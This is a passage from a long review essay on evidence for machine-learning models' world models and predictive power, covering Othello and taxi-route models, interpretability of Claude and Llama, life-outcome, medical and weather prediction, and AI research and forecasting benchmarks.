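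The model's internal representation of the board doesn't explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, the model often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board becomes readable. Most empty squares are legal moves by then, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the board representation still changed the predictions, which suggests that the model uses both the board and a simpler rule.

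Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello games, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. This is clear evidence for the forecast's second claim, because the models learned only by predicting unlabelled moves. But Othello is a favourable case, because the board has 64 squares, the rules are fixed, and a computer can generate as many games as the researchers want. When Li's team trained the same kind of model on about 110,000 championship games, the model chose an illegal move 5% of the time, and the best probe misclassified about 9.4% of squares.

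### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Making legal moves in a game is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it represents nothing about the board.

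The team proposed stricter tests based on whole sequences of moves. If two taxi routes have reached the same corner and have the same destination, a model with a correct map should accept the same sequences of further directions for both. The compression score measures how well a model does this, from 0 to 1.

The researchers trained three models on directions for journeys between Manhattan's roughly 4,600 intersections. Given a start, a destination and the turns so far ("north, northwest, east"), each model predicted the next turn. One was trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest under slightly altered distances, and a third on random walks through the streets. All three nearly always predicted a legal turn, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

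But their compression scores were poor. The team also tried to draw a map on which the random-walk model's routes would be possible. The map had to include streets labelled northwest that ran east, and flyovers above other streets. When the researchers instead put random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. When they forced detours on the shortest-route model by replacing 1% of its choices with random legal turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. At 10%, it fell to 8%.

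Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map. Their tests examine only a model's output, so they can show that its routes don't fit together but not why. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and found a good map. They could read the taxi's position from the activations and edit it. In 200 test cases, they moved the represented position to a different corner next to the destination. The model then gave the turn that leads from that corner to the destination in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when the edit used random intersections and 0% without the edit.

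The errors arose mainly because the model failed to track its position. It represents thousands of intersections with lists of 1,600 numbers, so the representations overlap. When the destination is still far away on a long journey, which was rare in training, the signal for the current position weakens and a similar one can replace it. The model then gives a turn that would be legal at another intersection. This may also explain why the reconstructed map looked so bad, since adding random errors to correct routes doesn't reproduce the errors that come from losing track of position.

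When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Success with detours rose only from 63% to 72%, so either the repair was incomplete or the model has other faults.

They also examined the other two models. In the table, the compression scores come from Vafa's team and the last two columns from Beckmann's. An intersection counts as readable if the probe recognised it at least 90% of the time.

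| Training routes | Compression score | Intersections readable | Streets readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Nearly shortest | 0.05 | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The original conclusion therefore still holds for the two models that learned from efficient routes. Vafa's probe had identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time in all three models, so average probe accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

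The random-walk model had the most training data, 4.7 billion tokens compared with 1.7 billion for the model trained on nearly shortest routes. But the kind of data probably mattered more than the amount, because random walks include side streets and wrong turns that an efficient driver avoids. A model can predict efficient routes well without learning about the streets off them, so more routes of the same kind might not have helped much.

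### Orbits without gravitation

A model can also learn something true about its data that isn't what researchers hoped for. Kepler predicted where planets would be by fitting ellipses to their paths. Newton explained the ellipses with a force, and his law also applies to problems that don't involve planets.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on simulated orbits. The model predicted planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. To test whether it had learned Newton's law, the team gave it a small amount of further training to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. This task should be easy to learn for a model that already represents masses and distances, but the predicted forces were poor. The team then used a program to search for a formula that fitted these forces. The program found a nonsensical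 law of gravitation, and a different one for different samples of solar systems.

This design measures what a model can readily reuse for a new purpose, which is close to what people expect from understanding. But it can't prove that the model represents no forces at all, because a little further training might fail to draw on them. In the same test, for example, Othello models tended to generalise from the set of legal next moves instead of from the whole board, although Li's and Nanda's edits had shown that such models use the board to predict moves.

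Part of the failure came from how the team presented the data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the orbit model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens. At the start of training, it had no indication that token 3,500 lies next to token 3,501. It never learned an accurate map of space, so it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

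Liu's team gave its own models ordinary numbers instead, with random noise added during training. When a model received the last 100 positions, a simple probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the model's activations with an $R^2$ of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit. For the force, $R^2$ was about 0.9. When the model received only the last two positions, $R^2$ was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. These results come from probes, so they don't show which quantities the models used.

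The models with the longer view predicted orbits more accurately, but they represented the ellipse rather than the law of force. This is a problem for the argument that better prediction leads to deeper comprehension. Liu and colleagues got a model to represent the force by restricting it to two positions, which they knew to do because Newton's equation needs only two. An ellipse does describe something real about orbits, so a model that fits one comprehends them to some degree. But that model would be little help in predicting the path of a spacecraft that fires its engines halfway through its orbit.

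### Concepts, facts and rules in language models

Language models are harder to study because no one can list everything a text is about in the way one can list the squares of a board. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose to look for three kinds of understanding, each built on the one before:

- Conceptual understanding means that a model connects the many ways in which a thing can appear to a single internal representation.
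- State-of-the-world understanding means that it links such representations into facts, for instance that Michael Jordan played basketball, and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding means that it has replaced a collection of memorised facts with a compact procedure that produces them.

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of the first kind comes from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a pattern in its activations, called a feature, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages, indirect descriptions and pictures. It reached its highest values only for that bridge. Beckmann and Queloz argue that this isn't enough for the feature to represent the bridge, because any model that compresses text well will contain quantities that correlate with things in the world. They say the model must also use the feature. The researchers tested this by fixing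 the feature at ten times its normal maximum. Claude then steered every conversation towards the bridge and, when someone asked about its physical form, replied that it was the bridge.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced the steps between prompt and answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku to study how features combine into facts. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) explains the method. The researchers train a second network to reproduce the model's calculations with units of which only a few are active at a time, which makes each unit easier to interpret. They then calculate how much each active unit contributes to later ones and remove the small contributions, leaving a diagram of the route from the prompt to the answer.

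One prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about, and it suggested visual disturbances. The diagram showed that the model reached this answer through features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt didn't mention. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's first suggestion became decreased appetite, a sign of the bile disorders it had also represented.

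This change would be hard to explain if the model had only associated the words of the prompt with "visual disturbances". But the trace covers a single prompt, and the second network reproduces the model only approximately.

The best evidence for principled understanding comes from arithmetic. A small network learned to add numbers that start again from zero at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. At first it seemed to have memorised its examples, but after much longer training it suddenly began to solve new ones. Nanda and other researchers analysed the network and found that it represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. It had in effect replaced memorised sums with a rule, as a model should according to the theoretical argument about prediction.

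A 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, which Queloz and Beckmann describe, found a related procedure in Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters. The model uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions such as "What month is eight months after June?" It turns June into 6 and adds 8 using several circles of different lengths. On a circle of length 5, the answer 14 falls at the same point as 4, 9 and 19, but on a circle of length 20 all four fall at different points. Later layers turn 14 into February. The procedure is the same whether the numbers stand for months, hours or plain quantities, so it is a better reason to trust the model with new sums than a list of correct answers would be.

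Claude 3.5 Haiku had gone through later training, but Griffiths and Musolesi also probed their four small models before any training on labelled questions. A model's table of word vectors gives the same vectors for "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog", so its other layers have to compute who bit whom. Before that training, probes on these layers reached F1 scores between 10 and 26, which suggests that some of this information was already readable.

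Griffiths and Musolesi also switched off neurons that respond mainly to one role in a sentence. Neurons for the agent, the one who acts, helped the smaller models answer but hindered the larger ones, while neurons for time helped at every size. A neuron that responds to agents therefore does not necessarily help a model find them. The larger models also spread information about roles more widely.

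### Sound mechanisms and shortcuts side by side

Late in an Othello game, the model seems to use a simple rule as well as its internal representation of the board. Queloz and Beckmann argue that language models mix methods in this way throughout, and call this polyphony. All parts of such a model read from the same running list of numbers and add their results to it, and no central part reconciles the results. Reliable procedures and crude shortcuts can therefore contribute to the same answer.

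Finding a shortcut inside a model doesn't prove that its method is unsound. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, one path runs from Dallas through Texas to Austin, while another goes straight from Dallas to Austin. When it adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the answer is near 92 and another determines that it ends in 5. Neither is enough alone, but together they give 95.

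Polyphony also weakens some conclusions that people draw from behaviour. After Claude solved the sum, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying, which it hadn't used. A person's correct explanation is fair evidence of how they worked out the answer, but a model's explanation may come from different mechanisms from those that produced its answer.

A model can score well by using a shortcut. GPT-2 learned to classify film reviews reliably as positive or negative, but partly by using the names of actors who often appeared in good or bad reviews. When researchers swapped the names, its classification often changed. A model can also fail a test despite having a sound mechanism. On a test of balancing brackets, a model scored almost zero because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones, and strengthening the reliable ones raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. Queloz and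 Beckmann therefore think that Mancoridis and colleagues went too far in calling their models' understanding an illusion. GPT-4o may have had a sound mechanism for rhyme that did not control what it wrote, and the tests of behaviour can't show whether it did.

Even experiments on a model's internals become harder to interpret. If researchers switch off a mechanism and the answer stays the same, the mechanism may have been irrelevant, or another may have taken over. In a study of GPT-2, twenty searches for the connections that perform a task found several sets that overlapped little, each sufficient for the task. A developer who monitored only one set could wrongly conclude that the model had stopped using a sound method.

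For these reasons, Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its hold. Depth is how accurate and general the model's mechanisms are, and hold is how reliably the right mechanisms control the output. Suppose a model uses a perfect procedure in 95% of test cases and a shortcut that is right 60% of the time in the rest. It scores 98%. If a hospital then uses it on unusual patients, and the perfect procedure controls the output in only half of the cases, its accuracy falls to 80%. Its understanding is as deep as before, but its hold is weaker, which could not have been predicted from the test score alone.

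Later training may work largely by improving this hold. Queloz and Beckmann describe a 2026 study by Venhoff and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model's planning, checking and backtracking corresponded to activation patterns that its base model already had. When a simple classifier chose which of these steps the base model should take next, most of the gap between the two models closed. In that case, pretraining supplied the separate skills, and later training mainly taught the model when to use them.

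Almost all of this evidence comes from models much smaller than the leading ones. The leading models have more room for memorised answers and are too complex to analyse completely. Queloz and Beckmann reply that results from small models prove what this type of network can learn, and that larger models, if anything, seem to generalise better. One proposed reason is that a small network has to neglect rare tasks in favour of common ones. Queloz and Beckmann add that researchers can check how a model performs one type of task without reconstructing the whole model.

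The last point is the most convincing, since the pre-eclampsia trace did exactly that. The others show that a leading model could have sound mechanisms, but Queloz and Beckmann accept that this doesn't establish that those mechanisms control its answer to a particular question. Queloz and Beckmann's own study of the taxi models gives a reason for caution about size. A narrower random-walk model, with layers of 384 numbers instead of 1,600, had a map of similar quality but completed 78% of journeys with detours, compared with 63% for the larger one.

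Doctors and judges can't trace for themselves how a closed model reaches its answers. Developers increasingly publish some evidence about a model's internal mechanisms when they release it, but users depend on what the developers choose to examine. Without such evidence, users can still test the model by changing details in a case, both ones that should affect the answer and ones that shouldn't, and checking whether the answer responds correctly.

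## Prediction studies: large records of lives, illness and weather

Many decisions depend on what will happen to a particular family, patient or place. If machines can predict these outcomes from abundant records, they could improve decisions whether or not they comprehend anything. Models trained on large records predict some outcomes very well and others hardly better than a simple formula does. The difference depends mostly on how predictable the outcome is, whether anyone recorded the facts that determine it, and whether new cases resemble old ones.

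### Six outcomes at age 15

In 2017, teams of researchers competed to predict how a group of American children and their families were doing when the children were 15. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes this competition, the Fragile Families Challenge. It used data from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Interviewers had questioned the parents, the children and their teachers, and visited the homes to test and measure the children. The competitors received 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine.

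The six outcomes were the child's grades, the child's grit, the family's material hardship, eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. The teams received the outcomes for half of the families, as training data, and had to predict them for the rest. The organisers scored each entry on families whose outcomes no team had seen, using

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

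where $y_i$ is the actual outcome, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average outcome in the training data. A perfect entry scores 1, and an entry that predicts the average for everyone scores 0.

The best of 160 teams reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error is $\sqrt{0.8}$, or 89%, of the error from guessing the average, and at 0.05 it is 97%. A simple regression with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and better than many of the others. Three variables described the mother at the child's birth (race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age nine.

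A prediction with a low $R^2$ can still be useful. Suppose half of all families have a 25% risk of eviction and the other half have a 5% risk, and a model predicts each family's risk exactly. Its $R^2$ is only 0.08, because it can't tell which of the high-risk families will lose their homes. But a charity that can help half of the families would reach 83% of those facing eviction by choosing the high-risk group. The stronger evidence against the forecast is that thousands of extra variables and complex methods added so little to a regression on four variables. Salganik and his co-authors advise policymakers to check whether a complex model beats a simple one before they pay for it.

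### Why the predictions failed

Ian Lundberg and other researchers later interviewed 40 families from the same study to find out why their lives were hard to predict. Their paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), combines the interviews with a standard way of dividing up prediction error. Let $x$ be everything recorded about a family, $f(x)$ the average outcome among all families with that same record, and $\hat{f}(x)$ the model's prediction. Then

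$$E\big[(y-\hat{f}(x))^2\big] = E\big[(y-f(x))^2\big] + E\big[(f(x)-\hat{f}(x))^2\big].$$

The first term, the irreducible error, comes from differences between families whose records are identical, so no method can remove it. In Nautilus' *Can the path of a child's life… be predicted using computer models?*, Lundberg gives the example of a parent's death during the child's adolescence, which no one could have predicted from earlier facts about income. The second term, the learning error, arises when a model finds the wrong pattern in the data, and data on more families would reduce it.

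This error is irreducible only for a given set of records. If a family lost its home because the landlord sold the building, a record of the sale might have made the eviction predictable. So collecting more facts about each family can reduce the first term, while collecting the same facts about more families reduces only the second.

The competition can't show how large each part was. The teams used many different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and combining them helped little, which suggests the choice of method wasn't the main problem. But the teams could easily have shared the same learning error, because they all learned from the same 2,100 or so families with known outcomes and had about six times as many variables as families. The competition tested very detailed records, but not a large number of them. It also didn't test unsupervised learning,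 since the teams trained on the outcomes they had to predict.

Social scientists had published more than 750 articles based on this study, and many believed that the articles had improved their understanding of children's lives, yet the predictions were poor. Salganik and colleagues suggest that this understanding may be poor, that prediction may be the wrong way to measure it, or that the understanding may be sound but not explain why lives are unpredictable. If much of the error is irreducible, a machine could comprehend families well and still predict their outcomes badly.

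### Medical histories as text

Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained models on the medical histories of 118 million patients, about 28,000 times the number of families in the challenge. The histories came from a database of the medical-software company Epic. The method resembles GPT-2's, with medical events instead of words. Each history becomes a sequence of tokens for diagnoses, test results, prescriptions, procedures and the passage of time, and the model learns to predict the next token. This training requires no added labels, although the diagnoses in the records are already doctors' judgements.

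To make a prediction, the program simulates many random continuations of a patient's history. If 15 of 60 simulated futures include a stroke within two years, the predicted risk is 25%. The same simulations can be used to predict other diseases or hospital visits, so one model can replace many separate ones.

The team also found a scaling law. As compute increased, the best model size and the best amount of data grew at nearly the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues had found for text. But the best ratio was about 1,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for text. Scores on nearly all the medical tasks the team checked rose smoothly as the loss fell, and most had not levelled off. This pattern is much more regular than the one Lourie and colleagues found for language models, perhaps because the medical tasks involve predicting the same kind of events that the model trains on.

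The researchers compared their largest model, with a billion parameters, to models trained separately for each of 78 tasks. One task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The usual measure for such tasks, AUROC, is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. The general model scored 0.770 and the best single-task model 0.717, so the general model would rank about 77 of 100 such pairs correctly and the single-task model about 72.

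On most of the tasks, the general model matched or beat the single-task models. Among patients being treated for high cholesterol, however, it was worse at predicting every diagnosis tested, and the researchers don't know why. In the general population, it beat the single-task models at predicting a first diagnosis for only one of six diseases by AUROC, though it did better on all six by a measure suited to rare outcomes. Too few simulations may explain part of this. For a patient whose true risk is 1%, there is a 55% chance that none of 60 simulations contains the disease ($0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$), in which case the estimated risk is zero.

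How early the model could predict a disease depended on how the disease develops. It flagged many patients with cancer or alcoholic liver disease, which usually develop slowly, well before their diagnosis. For acute pancreatitis, it did hardly better than chance until the day of diagnosis. The early warnings may partly reflect doctors' own suspicions. If a doctor suspects a disease and orders liver tests, the order appears in the record, and the model can raise its estimate of the patient's risk without detecting anything the doctor missed. Waxler and colleagues could not tell how often this happened.

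### A larger medical model, and the question of care

In November 2026, an overlapping team described a successor with 4.3 billion parameters, which used 2.2 times as much training compute (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026). *Curiosity-0826-4B* drew on the histories of 191 million patients, this time including children. The AUROC for predicting return to hospital rose from 0.772 to 0.799, but the average error in predicting the length of adults' hospital stays fell only from 2.85 to 2.77 days.

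Predictions of blood-test results improved much more, with errors 18% to 46% smaller. But the new model also divides test values into 30 ranges instead of 10, so an extremely high result no longer gets the same token as a moderately high one. The finer ranges may account for much of the gain, and the comparison can't separate their effect from that of scale. The best ratio of tokens to parameters also fell from about 1,000 to about 75 after the team changed the tokens and the training method, so a scaling law for medical histories evidently depends on how researchers encode them.

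Both teams tested their models by comparing predictions with what had already happened to patients, and no doctor treated anyone differently because of a prediction. Nagarathnam and colleagues state that several gaps remain before routine clinical use is feasible, and they call for studies that follow patients forward in time. They also warn that the model's prediction of what follows a change in treatment is not an estimate of the treatment's effect, because of the confounding that made the hospital's treatment look harmful. The new model can also predict only deaths that are recorded in the database, which may miss people who die at home.

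### Learned weather forecasts

Weather records are much easier to learn from than records of family life. The atmosphere follows physical laws, instruments measure it all over the world, and its state a few hours from now depends mostly on its state now. For decades, forecasters have relied on programs that calculate the weather from these laws. Learned models instead train on a record of past weather, usually ERA5. For 1979 to 2015, ERA5 contains about 54,000 global snapshots, spaced six hours apart. In the version used for FourCastNet, an early learned model, each snapshot has about 20 million numbers.

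The model learns to predict the next snapshot from the present one, then uses its own prediction to make the following one. This is self-supervised learning, but it relies on physics-based models. ERA5 comes from one that researchers adjust to fit observations, and learned models generally start their forecasts from an estimate of the current weather made in a similar way.

In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) compared their machine-learning model, WeatherNext Cyclones, with the leading physics-based global system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Both produce a set of possible outcomes to show how uncertain the forecast is. WeatherNext Cyclones did significantly better on 99.2% of the combinations of weather variable, altitude and forecast length tested. For cyclones in 2023 and 2024, its average error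 in position five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the physics-based system, which amounts to about 30 hours of extra warning at the same accuracy. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began using its predictions during the 2025 season.

A forecasting model can repeat errors in its training data. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, a related model, predicted the locations of cyclones better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but tended to underestimate their strongest winds. FGN had trained mostly on ERA5, which also underestimates these winds because its grid is too coarse to capture them.

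Alet and colleagues dealt with this by also training their model on measurements from nearly 5,000 actual cyclones. These measurements take up about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes for the global weather data. Three days ahead, the model's wind-speed forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised American physics-based model, an improvement equal to about ten years of earlier progress. Adding more of the coarse global data could not have achieved what this small set of cyclone measurements did. Physics-based models remain useful, though, and a combination of existing models still predicted wind speed better at longer range.

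### Record heat and unfair comparisons

People often need forecasts most when the weather is unlike anything in the local record. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) reported that the European centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast still consistently beat leading learned models in such cases. The learned models they tested were deterministic, meaning each gave a single forecast instead of an ensemble.

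In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison was unfair. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to reach 36 or 42 degrees, and the record is 41. A model trained to minimise its squared error will predict the average, 39, and so will never predict a record. A program that calculates a single physically possible future will predict one about half the time, but some of those records won't happen. Researchers who check only the days when a record was broken don't count those false alarms.

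Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, using temperatures over land in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the highest value between 1979 and 2017 for that place, month and hour. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a record and the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if not). The table gives the improvement in this score for forecasts three days ahead and the share of records that exceeded every future in the ensemble. That share varied with how far ahead the forecast looked.

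| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over the physics-based ensemble | Records above every predicted future |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | n/a | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (learned) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext2 (learned) | 24% | 9–17% |

The learned models clearly did best on the Brier score. On missed records, the physics-based ensemble did as well as they did after a standard statistical correction, so physics wasn't the main reason for its misses. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) also found that learned models have more potential accuracy on record-breaking events when the comparison corrects for the different kinds of forecast. For heat, the evidence now suggests that ensembles don't share the limits of the deterministic models, although Zhang and Engelke, two of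 the researchers behind the first study, had told Physics World (2026) that they suspected ensembles would.

Yet record-breaking weather in one place may not be new to a model. A temperature that has never occurred in London has occurred in many other places, and a learned model trains on data from all of them. To test whether a model can forecast an event that appears nowhere in its training data, researchers have to control what that data includes.

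### Cyclones removed from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the researchers removed every snapshot with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. For comparison, they prepared a set of the same size that kept all the strong storms, one that lacked strong storms only in the western Pacific, and one that lacked them only in the North Atlantic. They trained five models on each of these four sets and five on the full data, then tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressures fell below 970 hectopascals.

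The models trained on strong storms forecast the falling pressure fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. Removing a random quarter of the data made little difference. The models trained without any strong tropical storms failed. As a cyclone approached 988 hectopascals, the pressure they predicted fell more slowly, and it barely went below 980. When the researchers started a forecast from a storm that was already stronger than that, these models predicted that it would weaken.

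Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in a single day in 2023, shows how this could affect a decision. Almost all forecasts by the models trained on the full data reached Category 5 pressures, while the models trained without strong storms predicted a Category 3 hurricane, with no sign of error. A city relying on them would have prepared for too weak a storm. Their average scores would not have revealed the problem either, since they predicted global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of strong ones about as well as the other models.

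Some knowledge did carry over between oceans. Models trained without strong storms from the western Pacific, but with those from elsewhere, predicted that all the tested western Pacific storms would intensify. For three of 13 storms, they did about as well as the models trained on full data. Models trained without strong storms from the North Atlantic likewise predicted that all the tested storms there would intensify. The models could have learned separate patterns for each ocean instead, because the data show where each storm is.

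Strong storms outside the tropics didn't help, although many had equally low pressures and remained in all the training sets. Contrasts between warm and cold air drive those storms, while heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, so winds and pressure are related differently in the two kinds. The model carried over only what it had learned from the same process in another place. Under the two-part definition of comprehension, its inner structure supported right answers when the storms' location changed but not when their strength did.

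Other evidence on whether such models learn physics is mixed. In a real cyclone, the force from the pressure difference nearly balances the forces from the wind's curved path and the Earth's rotation. Sun's team found that this balance broke down within about 200 km of the centre in FourCastNet's forecasts, even with full training. But in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) calculated which small changes in the starting weather would most affect a 36-hour forecast of the storm Xynthia. A learned model and a physics-based one gave very similar answers, which would be surprising if the learned model had only stored familiar weather patterns.

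### Dubai's rain

The experiment with missing cyclones tested one early model, and newer ones might extrapolate better. A real case from April 2024 seemed at first to show that they could. Rainfall around Dubai averaged 60 mm in 12 hours over an area 100 km across, while the most in the models' training data for that area was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the time and place right but predicted less than the 33 mm maximum.

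The researchers credit the successes to "translocation", their term for learning from similar events in other regions. The training data contained many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, with as much rain or more. Further training on altered data, and an analysis of which regions influenced the models' predictions, supported this explanation. The team did not retrain the models from scratch without those storms, because that would have cost too much, so the evidence is weaker than in the cyclone experiment. But they found no sign that the models had extrapolated from Dubai's own lighter rains. The models also forecast some very extreme events poorly, even though those events were within the worldwide range of the training data.

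Forecasters can search the worldwide record for similar storms before they trust a prediction of this kind, but similar patients are harder to define. Nagarathnam and colleagues tested their model on people who were not in its training data but came from the same database. They have not yet shown how well it would work in a new setting, where doctors may order different tests and record different facts.

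## Controlled comparisons and trials: do decisions improve?

An accurate prediction improves a decision only if somebody acts on it. To test whether decisions improve, researchers can compare a machine's decisions with those people make separately on the same cases, or compare people's decisions with and without a machine's help. A machine can outperform people who work alone and still fail to help them. In the best trials of such help, researchers assign it at random, which removes the kind of confounding that made the hospital's treatment look harmful.

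### Choosing the next experiment

Machine-learning researchers must constantly decide which experiments are worth their limited computing time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts at this, using eight unpublished tasks such as selecting data to train a language model. The expert or model only described each experiment and interpreted the result. A separate AI program wrote the code and ran it on a single chip, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing time. The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and were paid to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

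The main measure is the computing time needed to reach the same score. If the best expert on a task needed 40 hours and a model reached that expert's score in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. The range is wide mainly because results varied greatly from task to task. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

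Efficiency can improve much faster than the quality of the final result. Suppose an expert's score reaches 95 after 20 hours and 100 after 40. A model that is always five points ahead reaches 100 in half the time, so it is twice as efficient, but its results are only slightly better. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

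The tasks also gave quick, reliable scores, which most everyday decisions don't. When the researchers hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. No expert attempted the harder version, and experts would probably have done worse on it too.

The team classified 540 of the models' submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature, nor did any of the experts' submissions. The experts were better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied by chance and then ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

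Models could also partly predict the results of experiments, which is a question about interventions, the second of Pearl's three levels. For each of 1,173 experiments, they received its description and the scores of earlier experiments in the same series. Models have so far closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. This suggests they represent something about how training methods work.

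TasteVal set the problems in advance, and choosing a problem may be harder for models. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the research that human communities in the same areas later pursued, and the agents fell well short. They were better at finding general directions than at turning them into the concrete approaches that people adopted. Generating up to 17 times more proposals didn't close the gap. This standard counts a good idea as a miss if no researcher has pursued it, so it may underrate original ideas. But any standard for choosing problems is hard to set. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and estimates that human researchers agree with the test's preferred answers only 77% of the time.

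### Forecasting contests

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting political, economic and other events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. ForecastBench's questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so a system can't have memorised the answers. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

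Progress had been quick. The institute's earlier *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that models would catch up in late 2026.

ForecastBench takes some questions from data series, such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and similar platforms, which combine people's forecasts into a price or probability. AI systems might be expected to do well on the data series questions because they can look up many figures quickly. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which often concern unusual events.

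Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its main objection is sound. The human forecasts come from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. The institute has to extrapolate from those forecasts to compare people with the latest machines, and it agrees that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

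Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined this using results up to 11 August. Of the 527 forecasters tested, human and machine, 442 had done worse than the market price they received with the question. None had done demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, but there is no clear evidence that either would give decision-makers a better forecast than the price on these questions.

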